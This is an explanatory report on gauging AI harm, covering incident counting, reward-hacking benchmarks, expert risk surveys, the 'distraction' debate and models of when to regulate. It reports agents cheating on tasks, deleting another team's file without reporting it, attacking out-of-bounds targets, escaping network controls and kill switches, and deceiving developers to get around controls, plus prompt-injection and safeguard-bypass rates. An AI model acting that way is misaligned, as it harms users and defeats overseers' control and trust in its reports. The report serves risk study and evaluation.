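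The one-in-100 ratio is invented, and nobody knows the real one for AI. Industries with long safety records collect near misses systematically, but AI has no widely adopted system for doing so, according to Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. Definitions also differ on whether near misses count. The AI Incident Database includes near harm, while the OECD's definition of an incident and the European Union's definition of a serious incident require actual harm. California's definition includes loss of control over a frontier model only if it causes death or injury, but also includes some cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, even if nobody gets hurt.

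It is also unclear how to count repeated failures. More than 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which could count as one incident or as more than 700. Sidhu and colleagues list how to count such failures among the field's open problems. The count also depends on how thoroughly people search. Anthropic, for example, found a fourth incident when it searched its records again. Any count of near misses should therefore state how many runs were searched.

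The number of safeguards that failed is probably a better measure of severity than the number of near misses. An agent that tries to reach the internet and is blocked has shown a bad tendency but posed little danger. In OpenAI's September escape, the network restrictions and a kill switch both failed. No one was hurt, but these failures left much less protection between the model and the outside world.

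Response times need similar care. The European Commission's reporting template asks for an incident's start, end and detection dates without formally defining them, so the end could be when engineers fixed the system or when the harm stopped. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's response took about seven weeks counting from when its staff first noticed agents leaving each other messages. It took five days counting from Hugging Face's public announcement on 16 July to OpenAI's confirmation on 21 July. Either figure could be useful, provided a trend uses the same measure throughout.

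Harm that AI systems cause without human direction should be counted separately because it shows whether misalignment is dangerous in practice. Government tests have gone wrong as well as the companies' own. Muncaster (2026), in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI models attacked real people and organisations during tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. Such cases have done limited damage so far. A death or a large loss caused by an agent in ordinary use would be much stronger evidence of rising severity than another break-in during a test on the same scale as earlier ones.

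### How often models break the rules

Researchers can gather evidence before accidents happen by giving models tasks with tempting shortcuts. Taking a shortcut to get a good score without doing the job properly is called reward hacking. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

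Gray Swan tested 20 models for reward hacking (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). The test used 25 scenarios across 11 simulated work environments and ran each variant five times. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the 25 scenarios.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
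| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Four models that anyone can download | Various | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance, but the small gaps may be. A model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, so Fable 5.2's result could come almost entirely from a single weakness. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

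The tracker has only just started, so it can't show a trend yet. Opus 5.5 cheated less than the older Opus 5, which is encouraging, but two models from one company are too few to establish a trend. The score gives every cheat the same weight, whether the model skipped a tedious check or destroyed a colleague's work. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them, but this also makes the items harder for outsiders to criticise. It pays for the public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

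A model with a low cheating score can still be unsafe in other ways. Gray Swan also tests resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page. Faisal notes that Google's newest models were among the most resistant, while attackers succeeded against one Nvidia model 94.3% of the time within 15 attempts.

The results also depend heavily on the test. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models tasks with shortcuts such as skipping a verification step or tampering with the code that marks the work, and the lowest cheating rate among the models was 0%. But all five models that AISI tested for cheating on cybersecurity tasks took banned shortcuts. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that when AISI asked the models afterwards whether they had cheated, fewer than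 half of their answers described the cheating as wrong.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version of the model that came top in Gray Swan's test, attacked out-of-bounds targets more often than two of OpenAI's older models had. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software or services they rely on. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity, and nobody was at risk because another AI model simulated the whole environment. The two results don't conflict, because they concern different versions, tasks and safeguards. A cheating rate therefore means little on its own, and showing a trend requires repeating the same test under the same conditions.

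The rate of cheating could fall while its severity rises. According to The Decoder, AISI warned that the consequences of cheating could grow as models become more capable, even if they cheat no more often. If the rate halves but each cheat does ten times as much damage, the expected damage per run is five times as high. Testers should record what each cheat would have done outside the test, which they rarely do now.

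Cheating can also be hard to detect. AISI uses an AI model to look for it in long records of other models' actions. The model may miss some cases, so AISI treats its figures as lower bounds. Human inspectors can be unreliable too. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids this problem by planting known loopholes in programming tasks, so that software can detect when an agent uses one. This makes the counts more dependable, but only for the loopholes that somebody thought to plant.

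Agents may also behave worse together than alone. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer rejected a cheat, 34% of agents still cheated afterwards. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. A company that runs hundreds of agents together can't assume that testing one agent will predict how the group will behave.

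Tests of finished models also cannot reveal what happened earlier in development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose long before the model was due for release.

Gray Swan's tests of biological and chemical misuse measure how often an attacker gets past a model's safeguards, not whether the answers would help to make a weapon. Each attempt had a 2.9% chance of getting past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards for biological weapons and a 1.4% chance for chemical ones. If attempts were independent, someone who made 50 attempts at the biological safeguards would have about a 77% chance of getting past them at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, but Gray Swan did find that safeguards weaken under sustained pressure. The most useful evidence on severity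 would come from experiments that compare two similar groups of novices attempting a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task, one with AI and one without.

### Tests that participants have proposed

*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) suggests five tests of whether AI is still following the pattern of earlier technologies. One is whether simple trends still predict AI's performance. If those trends failed abruptly across many fields, that would suggest a break from the pattern. One well-known trend has already changed, as METR's doubling time for the length of tasks AI can complete has fallen from about seven months to 3.6, but progress can be dangerous even when it is predictable.

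Predicting the technology is also easier than predicting its effects. In a 2021 essay, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, predicted what 2026 would look like. Narayanan and Kapoor call his technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say his predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, and Kokotajlo has conceded the second point. So AI could pass the forecastability test even if its social effects surprised every institution.

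The self-improvement test is whether systems materially improve their own training, evaluation or deployment without human oversight. METR found that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, probably mostly because of AI, which arguably counts as a material improvement. But it doesn't meet the oversight condition as long as people direct the research.

The governance test comes closest to measuring severity. Existing institutions are coping if audits, adversarial testing and incident reporting reliably reduce harm, but not if harm grows faster than oversight. There is evidence that scrutiny works, from driverless cars and ChatGPT's answers to suicidal users, and that it can fall behind, from OpenAI's second containment failure two months after the company began tightening its controls. Makrehchi gives no numbers for "reliably" or "materially", so two fair-minded people could score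 the same year differently. The last two tests are whether computing power, energy and data still limit AI, and whether job markets, schools and the law can adapt within years or face more change within months than they can absorb.

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will gain no meaningful lead over trained people at political forecasting, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. These predictions are also testable in principle, but they allow the human side to improve with better tools, including AI. That could make the forecasting prediction impossible to refute, because a human team that is allowed to copy the AI's answer will rarely do much worse than the AI. A fair test would fix the team's tools in advance. Narayanan and Kapoor's original wording allowed "simple automated tools", which is a sensible limit.

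The prediction about persuasion is more directly relevant to severity. If a careful experiment found that AI was far better than trained people at persuading volunteers to give up small sums of money, the result would refute the prediction and suggest that larger losses to fraud could follow.

In their September 2025 restatement, Narayanan and Kapoor also described plans for an early warning system based on their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents. The system would show when agents had crossed the capability thresholds needed to transform particular fields. They think crossing these thresholds is necessary for large effects but not always sufficient, and they accept that it will put much more strain on their claims about outside barriers. Their view therefore faces its hardest test only once very capable systems exist, because small harms from weak systems are consistent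 with both views. If harms stayed small after systems had passed the thresholds, that would be real support for theirs.

The joint statement in Asterisk shows why the next few years may not settle the matter. It grew out of a workshop in July 2025 at which members of both camps spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future, and failed to find any. Instead they agreed on several expectations:

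- By 2027 or 2028, AI could outscore the best people on all the tests of capability that leading developers were then using.
- At the end of 2029, AI might still be unable to book a flight reliably on an ordinary website.
- Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029. Early that year, people will still do most jobs, and AI will not be able to discover new science independently.

If all of this comes true, it will do little to settle the debate, because both sides expected it. A surprise would be more informative, and OpenAI's mathematical results of October 2026 may already be one. People chose the problems, so it is debatable whether this was independent discovery. But the results are much closer to independent discovery than the statement suggests AI would get so soon.

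In Asterisk, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed or stopped being useful if strong AGI is developed and in use within ten years. The *AI 2027* team offered no equally clear condition. They think it more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated within the decade, so if 2035 passes without it, they will have been wrong, but not absurdly so. The two groups said they were working together on measurements that could distinguish between their predicted futures earlier.

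### Who holds the missing data

No single organisation can see all the signs that an AI system is causing harm. As Sidhu and colleagues explain, those signs are scattered among developers, cloud providers, partner companies and the businesses that build products on top of a model. Each has a different part of what the indicators require:

- **Developers** know how many people use their models, how often monitors raise an alarm, and what unreleased models have done in tests.
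- **Businesses that deploy AI** know which systems an agent could reach, what it did there and how long the repairs took.
- **Banks, insurers and security companies** know about losses and failed attacks that never reach the news.
- **Victims** are sometimes the only people who know that anything went wrong. One study of AI cloud services found that people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

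Combining these records would be difficult even if everyone agreed to share them. Detailed logs may contain private conversations, and removing names doesn't always make them anonymous. Categories also go out of date. Sidhu and colleagues note that a classification of AI methods from before the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". But if officials keep changing the categories, they can no longer compare one year with another.

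Developers hold the largest share of this evidence, and they have reasons to keep some of it secret. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help criminals and that some, such as training details, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic has therefore given a METR team access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish its assessments. This is an improvement over asking the public to trust the company, but it has limits, since Anthropic redacted parts of METR's assessment of the company's AI research.

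Evaluators with this kind of access have mostly examined models and safety practices. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (18 September 2026), signed by more than 100 people, asks every frontier company to let these evaluators also assess significant incidents of real-world harm. It says evaluators should not belong to the companies they assess or accept payment that depends on their findings.

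*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the Forum's more detailed independence rules are too weak, because they overlook evaluators who recently worked for the company or have a job offer from it, and can't remove the pressure on evaluators who hope to be given access again. The objection is fair and applies to any arrangement in which the company chooses its evaluators. It would help if companies admitted several evaluators and let them publish their disagreements, as the letter requests, because a lenient assessment is easier to spot beside a strict one.

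Developers could publish some of the most useful figures while revealing very little about how their models work. Every three months, a developer could report, under fixed definitions, how many tasks its agents carried out, how many caused serious harm, and how many were stopped only by the last safeguard. Outsiders could then calculate the rate of serious harm per task.

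## How do experts rank the risks, and does concern about catastrophe crowd out present harms?

Until developers publish such figures, governments have to rely largely on expert judgement about harms that have not happened yet. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and the estimates cover the five years to September 2030.

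The experts considered 24 risks, from toxic content to AI pursuing goals of its own, and rated only those they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once on the assumption that governments and companies would add no new AI safeguards, and once on the assumption that they would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". These are the five risks with the highest average severity:

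| Risk | Chance of catastrophe without new safeguards (95% interval) | With pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics (racing) | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | Between 5% and 10% |

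"Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people deliberately using AI to do harm. "Dangerous capabilities" covers harm from an AI system's abilities, such as hacking or deceiving people, whether the cause is misuse, misalignment or an accident.

The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if no new safeguards are adopted. With new safeguards, no risk fell below 5%, and five stayed above 10%: the three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%).

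The order of the risks is less certain than the table suggests. The average severity of these five risks ranged only from 3.44 to 3.49 on a five-point scale, and most of the intervals overlap. The intervals also understate the disagreement among experts, because they show how far the panel's average might move with a different sample of similar experts. Individual experts differed sharply over how likely a catastrophe was. Each expert could name three top concerns, but only 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most popular choice.

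The experts agreed much more about who would suffer and who should act. They considered AI users and the general public the most vulnerable, and gave most of the responsibility to governments and the developers of general-purpose models. This finding doesn't depend on anyone's ability to estimate small probabilities.

### Who answered, and how

The researchers invited 826 experts directly or through colleagues, and 163 of them (20%) took part. The other participants came through targeted outreach and a public self-nomination form. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that worried people are probably more likely to volunteer for such a survey. The entry requirements may have added to this effect, because nearly everyone on the panel had worked on AI risk for at least two years, and people who found the risks overblown would probably have moved to other work.

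The number of experts per risk ranged from 163 for lack of transparency to only 34 for environmental harm. The environmental figure is hard to take literally, because catastrophic environmental damage on the study's scale means devastation across a continent or worse, which data centres are very unlikely to cause by 2030.

Asking experts to divide points among several boxes may have inflated the smaller estimates. People tend to put some points in every box, and an expert with no opinion who divided them evenly would have given catastrophe 20%. The panel didn't divide points evenly throughout, since that would have produced an average severity of 3.0 rather than about 3.5. But the tendency to put some points in every box could help explain why the panel gave toxic content at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe even with safeguards. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario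 Analysis* (2026) lists framing, selection and anchoring among the known weaknesses of expert surveys, and a Delphi study encourages anchoring by showing people the group's earlier answers.

The safeguards scenario was also vague. Saeri and colleagues described it in one sentence to avoid anchoring the experts on details, and they accept that different people may have imagined different policies. One expert might have pictured voluntary testing and another a licensing law. The fall from 21.5% to 12% shows that the panel thought moderate effort would help a lot, but it doesn't show which measures would be needed or what they would cost.

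The answers are also a year old, and some of the experts would presumably answer differently today. One thought frontier models might complete engineering tasks of 40 to 80 hours by 2030. METR's latest measurements already put the best models at about a working week.

### How large is a catastrophe?

Saeri and colleagues count $100 billion in losses, a million deaths and the worldwide collapse of democracy each as a catastrophe, though these harms are far from equivalent. American transport regulators value a life saved at more than $10 million when they assess a safety rule. At that rate, a million deaths would equal a loss of more than $10 trillion, over a hundred times the financial threshold. Saeri and colleagues accept that the levels may not match, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths.

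The world could lose $100 billion without any single disaster. Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Global Cybercrime Damages*, estimate that cybercrime, including online fraud, costs about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. If AI raised that by 20%, the extra cost would reach $100 billion in one year, and a 4% increase would be enough if losses can accumulate over the study's five years. Lukosiute and colleagues add that the data are too poor to detect such an increase directly, so losses could cross this threshold without anyone noticing.

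A sudden attack on that scale would be much harder to carry out. According to GovAI's *Threat Modeling*, a catastrophic cyberattack on the American power grid would have to cut power to around 100 million people for roughly a week. That is about 10,000 times more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused.

It isn't clear which of these the experts had in mind. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) describes a catastrophic outcome as "an event", but Saeri and colleagues asked how severe the harm would be over five years. At least one expert reasoned in annual totals, writing that it would be hard to keep the cost of AI discrimination under $20 billion a year, which adds up to $100 billion over five years. So the 21.5% is not a reliable estimate of the chance of a disaster that would halt normal life worldwide.

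The estimates also should not be added together. Eighteen risks at 10% each would come to 180%, which is impossible. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%, but they overlap heavily. Suppose two companies race to release a model, neither tests it properly, no regulator steps in, and a terrorist uses it to design a pathogen. This one catastrophe could count under competitive dynamics, governance failure, dangerous capabilities, and weapons. Saeri and colleagues did not ask experts for an overall probability, and they warn against inferring a high one from the separate figures.

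### Why other forecasts are so much lower

The best-known alternative is a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit. According to Hadshar, it brought together 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. The institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public, and its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports their answers from May and June 2026. Users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, answered a question with a much lower threshold, *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*.

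| Forecasters | What has to happen | Deadline | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users, early 2025 | AI malfunction kills 100 people or costs $1 billion | Before 2032 | 80% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI-driven event kills 50 people or costs $100 billion | End of 2050 | 70% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | End of 2050 | 62% |
| Saeri and colleagues, highest single risk | More than 1 million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or comparable intangible harm | September 2030 | 21.5% |
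| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of humanity | 2030 | 0.08% if AI progress is slow, 1% if rapid |
| Earlier forecasting tournaments | About 800 million deaths | 2030 | 0.01% to 0.35% |

Much of the spread comes from different definitions. The tournaments set their threshold at 800 million deaths, 800 times the Delphi study's one million. If the chance of a disaster falls in proportion to its size, as in the earthquake pattern, a 21.5% chance of a million deaths corresponds to about a 0.03% chance of 800 million, which is within the tournaments' range. Nobody knows whether AI disasters would follow that pattern, but the two sets of estimates don't necessarily conflict.

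The institute's question about 50 deaths or $100 billion is a better test, because its financial threshold matches the Delphi study's and its death threshold is much lower. Both experts and superforecasters thought that if such an event happens by 2050, there is a one-in-four chance of it happening by 2031. For the experts, that implies a roughly 16% chance of such an event by 2031. The Delphi panel gave a higher figure for a single risk, with a slightly earlier deadline. Intangible harms and accumulated losses may explain some of the difference, but the Delphi panel was probably also more pessimistic. Saeri and colleagues say their figures agree with those of forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", which would allow the true figure to be about 2%.

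The low forecasts are also open to doubt. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* reports that in the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave an average probability of only 9.7% to AI advances that later happened, while experts gave them 24.6%. The newer panel may also be underestimating progress. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert saw a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. Mathematicians proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, with the help of AI in November 2026, about a year after the forecast appeared. People who underestimate AI progress don't necessarily underestimate its harm, but the institute's experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 about twelve times higher if progress is rapid.

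Surveys with less worried participants also find a wide range of opinion. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which argues for a ban, cites a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, most of whom don't work on AI risk. Of those who answered, 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at everything.

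In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 participants who were chosen because they disagreed spent weeks trying to resolve their disagreement. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Neither group changed its view much. Hardly anyone in either group would believe the average of the two estimates, so a leader learns more from the range.

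### The charge of distraction

Some critics think that discussing such numbers is harmful because it draws attention away from people AI is already hurting. The argument became common in 2023, after AI scientists and company heads compared the danger to pandemics and nuclear war. A *Nature* editorial that June, to which *Big bang, low bar* responds, urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, said that putting hypothetical harms first "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention".

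Britain's House of Lords similarly found the apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, though it did not rule out catastrophe, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The paper itself argues that wealthy countries' concern about future suffering can leave them ignorant of actual suffering elsewhere, and mentions the misinformation campaigns Kenya experienced before today's chatbots.

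Another version of the argument is that talk of extinction makes AI sound immensely powerful, which attracts investment and adds to the hype. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) replies that the investment may have caused the fear instead, and that ChatGPT could have caused the investment. It is more sympathetic to the complaint about technology executives, and accepts that those who resist regulation while promising to regulate themselves could well distract from present harms.

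All these versions assume that total attention to AI is fixed, but it might not be. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that one worry about AI usually strengthens the others, just as someone who reads about a plane crash may start to wonder about airport security too.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the effect on the public in three experiments during 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another read about immediate harms such as bias, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how far AI could cause various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely and serious these were.

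The headlines about existential threats raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause such catastrophes by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capacity to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the increase in the third could easily be chance after adjusting for the number of hypotheses tested. In every group, people thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

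One result suggested that reading about existential threats might distract people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after the same correction. In the third experiment, which repeated the question with 4,800 people, ratings were 0.11 points higher, a difference indistinguishable from zero. One result like the first is unsurprising among so many comparisons, and the larger experiment deserves more weight.

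These experiments are good evidence that frightening headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs, but they are much weaker evidence about governments. A survey participant can rate two dangers nine out of ten, but a parliamentary committee has limited time, and the hours it spends on superintelligence can't go to benefit fraud algorithms. The participants also read only a few headlines and answered straight away, whereas the critics worry about years of coverage. Hoes was careful in a University of Zurich announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

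Warnings of catastrophe may be a poor way to win public attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, they argue that campaigns about extinction have not mobilised people for long, and that concern rises more when messages deal with nearby harms such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. If they are right, campaigners who fear a catastrophe have a practical reason to talk about present harms as well.

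### Where officials and funders put their effort

The evidence on institutions is thinner, and much of it dates from the first wave of alarm in 2023. That October, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as dangerous capabilities. A few days later, the British government's summit at Bletchley Park gave more weight to catastrophe, as critics had feared. Three of its four round tables on risk covered related subjects, and the fourth covered threats to democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers answered that existing national and international bodies were better placed to handle the other harms, which is reasonable if those bodies do handle them.

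Funders also kept supporting work on present harms. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. On 1 November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for efforts focused largely on present harms.

These examples are evidence against a sudden collapse of interest in present harms, but they can't show what would have happened without the talk of extinction. Interest in every aspect of AI surged after ChatGPT appeared, so work on present harms could have grown, but less than it otherwise would have. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (September 2026), a review, calls the distraction claim contested and says the effects on political agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention remain open. It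 also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. A proper test would track how many staff a regulator assigns to each kind of harm, and whether complaints about present harms wait longer after catastrophic risks make the news.

### Two harms, two kinds of response

A government can avoid some of this competition by asking what each problem needs rather than which camp is right. The World Internet Conference's four combinations of urgency and consequence can help with this because they sort particular situations, not whole risk areas. As the Conference points out, two situations within the same risk area can call for different responses.

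Voice-cloning fraud is an urgent problem with fairly local effects. Criminals can copy a successful trick within days, but each case affects few people, so the priority is to contain the spread. Banks and telephone companies would share reports of new tricks, warn likely targets, and help victims get their money back.

AI assistance with biological weapons is an urgent problem whose effects could be widespread and hard to reverse. It has caused no known pandemic, but it is urgent because the time to intervene is short. If a developer lets people download a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen, nobody can recall the copies. Intervention is most useful before release, when testers can look for the dangerous ability and the developer can still strengthen the safeguards or postpone the launch.

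The remaining combinations cover slower or smaller problems. A gradual loss of junior jobs calls for years of monitoring and timely changes to training, while an office tool that sometimes garbles meeting minutes needs only routine quality control.

Mostly different people would handle the fraud and the pathogen. The fraud calls for bank investigators, telephone engineers and police, while the pathogen calls for biologists, model testers and the companies that sell synthetic DNA. But both problems compete for ministers' time and for the few officials who understand frontier AI, so the critics' worry is most justified there.

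The ranking of either problem could change. If AI-assisted fraud added tens of billions of dollars a year to global losses, its effects would no longer be local, even if the typical victim still lost a few hundred dollars. If a developer kept the model on its own computers, it could cut off access when somebody found a way around the safeguards. That would leave more time to intervene, unless someone had already obtained the instructions.

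## Is it better to act early or to wait for stronger evidence?

If a government could still cut off access to a dangerous model next year, it may reasonably want to study the model first. But it can't be sure that cutting off access will still work then, or that the evidence will be much better. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". They say evidence about AI comes slowly because capabilities change within months, while effects on society take years to show. Tests before release also don't reliably predict what a model will do in use, and developers have commercial reasons to keep what they know to themselves. Even their report, which appeared in February 2026 and covered research published before December 2025, could not cover the Hugging Face incident five months later.

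The problem is much older than AI. In a 1980 book on the social control of technology, David Collingridge argued that people can easily change a new technology only before they know what harm it will do. When cars were new, a British royal commission thought their worst effect was the dust they raised from untarred roads. By the time fumes and road deaths were the obvious problems, millions of people had arranged their lives around driving. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that control gets harder because groups with an interest in keeping a technology form around it.

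AI fits this pattern only in part, because the severity of Collingridge's dilemma depends on how a developer distributes its product. A company that runs a chatbot on its own computers can change it for every user even after hundreds of millions of people have come to rely on it, as OpenAI apparently did with ChatGPT's answers to suicidal users. But a developer that lets people download a model loses most of its control on the day of release, before any interest group has formed.

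Collingridge advised favoring decisions that are easy to correct if they turn out to be wrong. His dilemma is about when to control a technology and leaves open who should decide, so Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, review his work with accountability and public engagement in mind.

### What it is worth to keep a choice open

Economists can put a value on being able to correct a decision. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied whether to develop a natural area when the development would be irreversible and better information was coming. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a dam is worth 10 units more than the valley it would flood, and a 40% chance that it is worth 10 less. Building it now is worth 2 on average (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10), so it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. But if a year's study would show which case is true, the government could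 build only in the good case, which is worth 6 on average (0.6 × 10). It should therefore wait unless the delay would lose more than 4 units of value. Economists call this extra 4 the option value of waiting, which exists because the government can still build the dam after the study but can't restore the valley once it is flooded.

Releasing a dangerous model for download is hard to reverse, so the value of keeping options open can favour caution about technology. It can also favour caution about regulation, because some rules are hard to undo. A licensing law may drive small companies out of the market, and the large ones that remain will lobby to keep it. *Radical Optionality*, by Winter and Bullock, warns that governments may lock in badly designed rules if they act too early, and may miss the time for meaningful governance if they act too late. Leaders have to ask which mistake would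 be harder to reverse and how much harm each would do.

### A model with two dates

In a simple model of this choice, a risk has a chance *p* of being severe, and would do damage *D* if it were severe and nobody acted. A government can act now or later, at the same cost *c*. Acting now prevents a share *e*₁ of the damage, and acting later prevents a share *e*₂. A government that waits learns whether the risk is severe, and acts only if it is.

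The expected total of costs and damage is then:

- **Acting now:** *c* + *p*(1 − *e*₁)*D*
- **Waiting:** *p*[*c* + (1 − *e*₂)*D*]

Acting now is better when

*c*(1 − *p*) < *pD*(*e*₁ − *e*₂)

The left side is the expected amount the government wastes on a false alarm. The right side is the expected damage that only early action can prevent. (The formula holds as long as late action would still be worth its cost if the risk proved severe.)

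If *p* = 0.1, *D* = 100, *e*₁ = 0.5 and *e*₂ = 0.2, the right side is 0.1 × 100 × 0.3 = 3. Dividing by 0.9 gives about 3.3, the highest cost at which early action is worthwhile. The inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for AI.

Suppose the actual cost of acting is 4. The expected total is 10 if the government never acts, 9 if it acts now, and 8.4 if it waits and then acts only if necessary. An official who compares acting now only with never acting would therefore act too soon. If the cost is 3, the expected total is 8 for acting now and 8.3 for waiting, so the official should act now.

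The table shows the highest cost at which acting now is the better choice, with *D* still at 100 and *e*₁ at 0.5.

| Chance that the risk is severe | Late action prevents 50% | Late action prevents 40% | Late action prevents 20% | Late action prevents 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| 10% | 0 | 1.1 | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| 20% | 0 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 10.0 |

If late action works as well as early action, waiting is the better choice unless the harm is certain. How much effectiveness is lost by waiting matters as much as the probability of harm. At a 10% chance of severe harm, the highest cost worth paying for early action is four times as high if late action would prevent only 10% of the damage as it is if late action would prevent 40%. Doubling the probability makes less difference.

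Public debate focuses on how likely a harm is, and experts' estimates differ by orders of magnitude. It is often easier to investigate how long leaders have to act. Officials can find out whether a developer could withdraw a model, how quickly hospitals install security updates, and how long it takes to train inspectors. Two people who disagree about whether a risk is 5% or 20% might still agree that acting after release would be too late.

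The assumption that the government will learn the truth by waiting biases the model toward waiting. If the government learned nothing, it would face the same decision later with weaker tools, and early action would be worth a cost of up to 5 (*pe*₁*D*) instead of 3.3. Poor evidence is therefore a reason to wait only if the evidence is likely to improve. However, a rule written later may be better designed and cheaper, which the model doesn't account for.

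### How economists have modelled the choice

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how fast an economy should adopt a technology that raises growth but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If a disaster happens, some sectors will be unable to go back to the old technology, just as secondary schools might be unable to get rid of chatbots after finding that they harm learning. Each year without a disaster lowers the chance that one will ever come. In the paper's numerical example, that chance starts at 20%, and if a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without one, the chance falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%.

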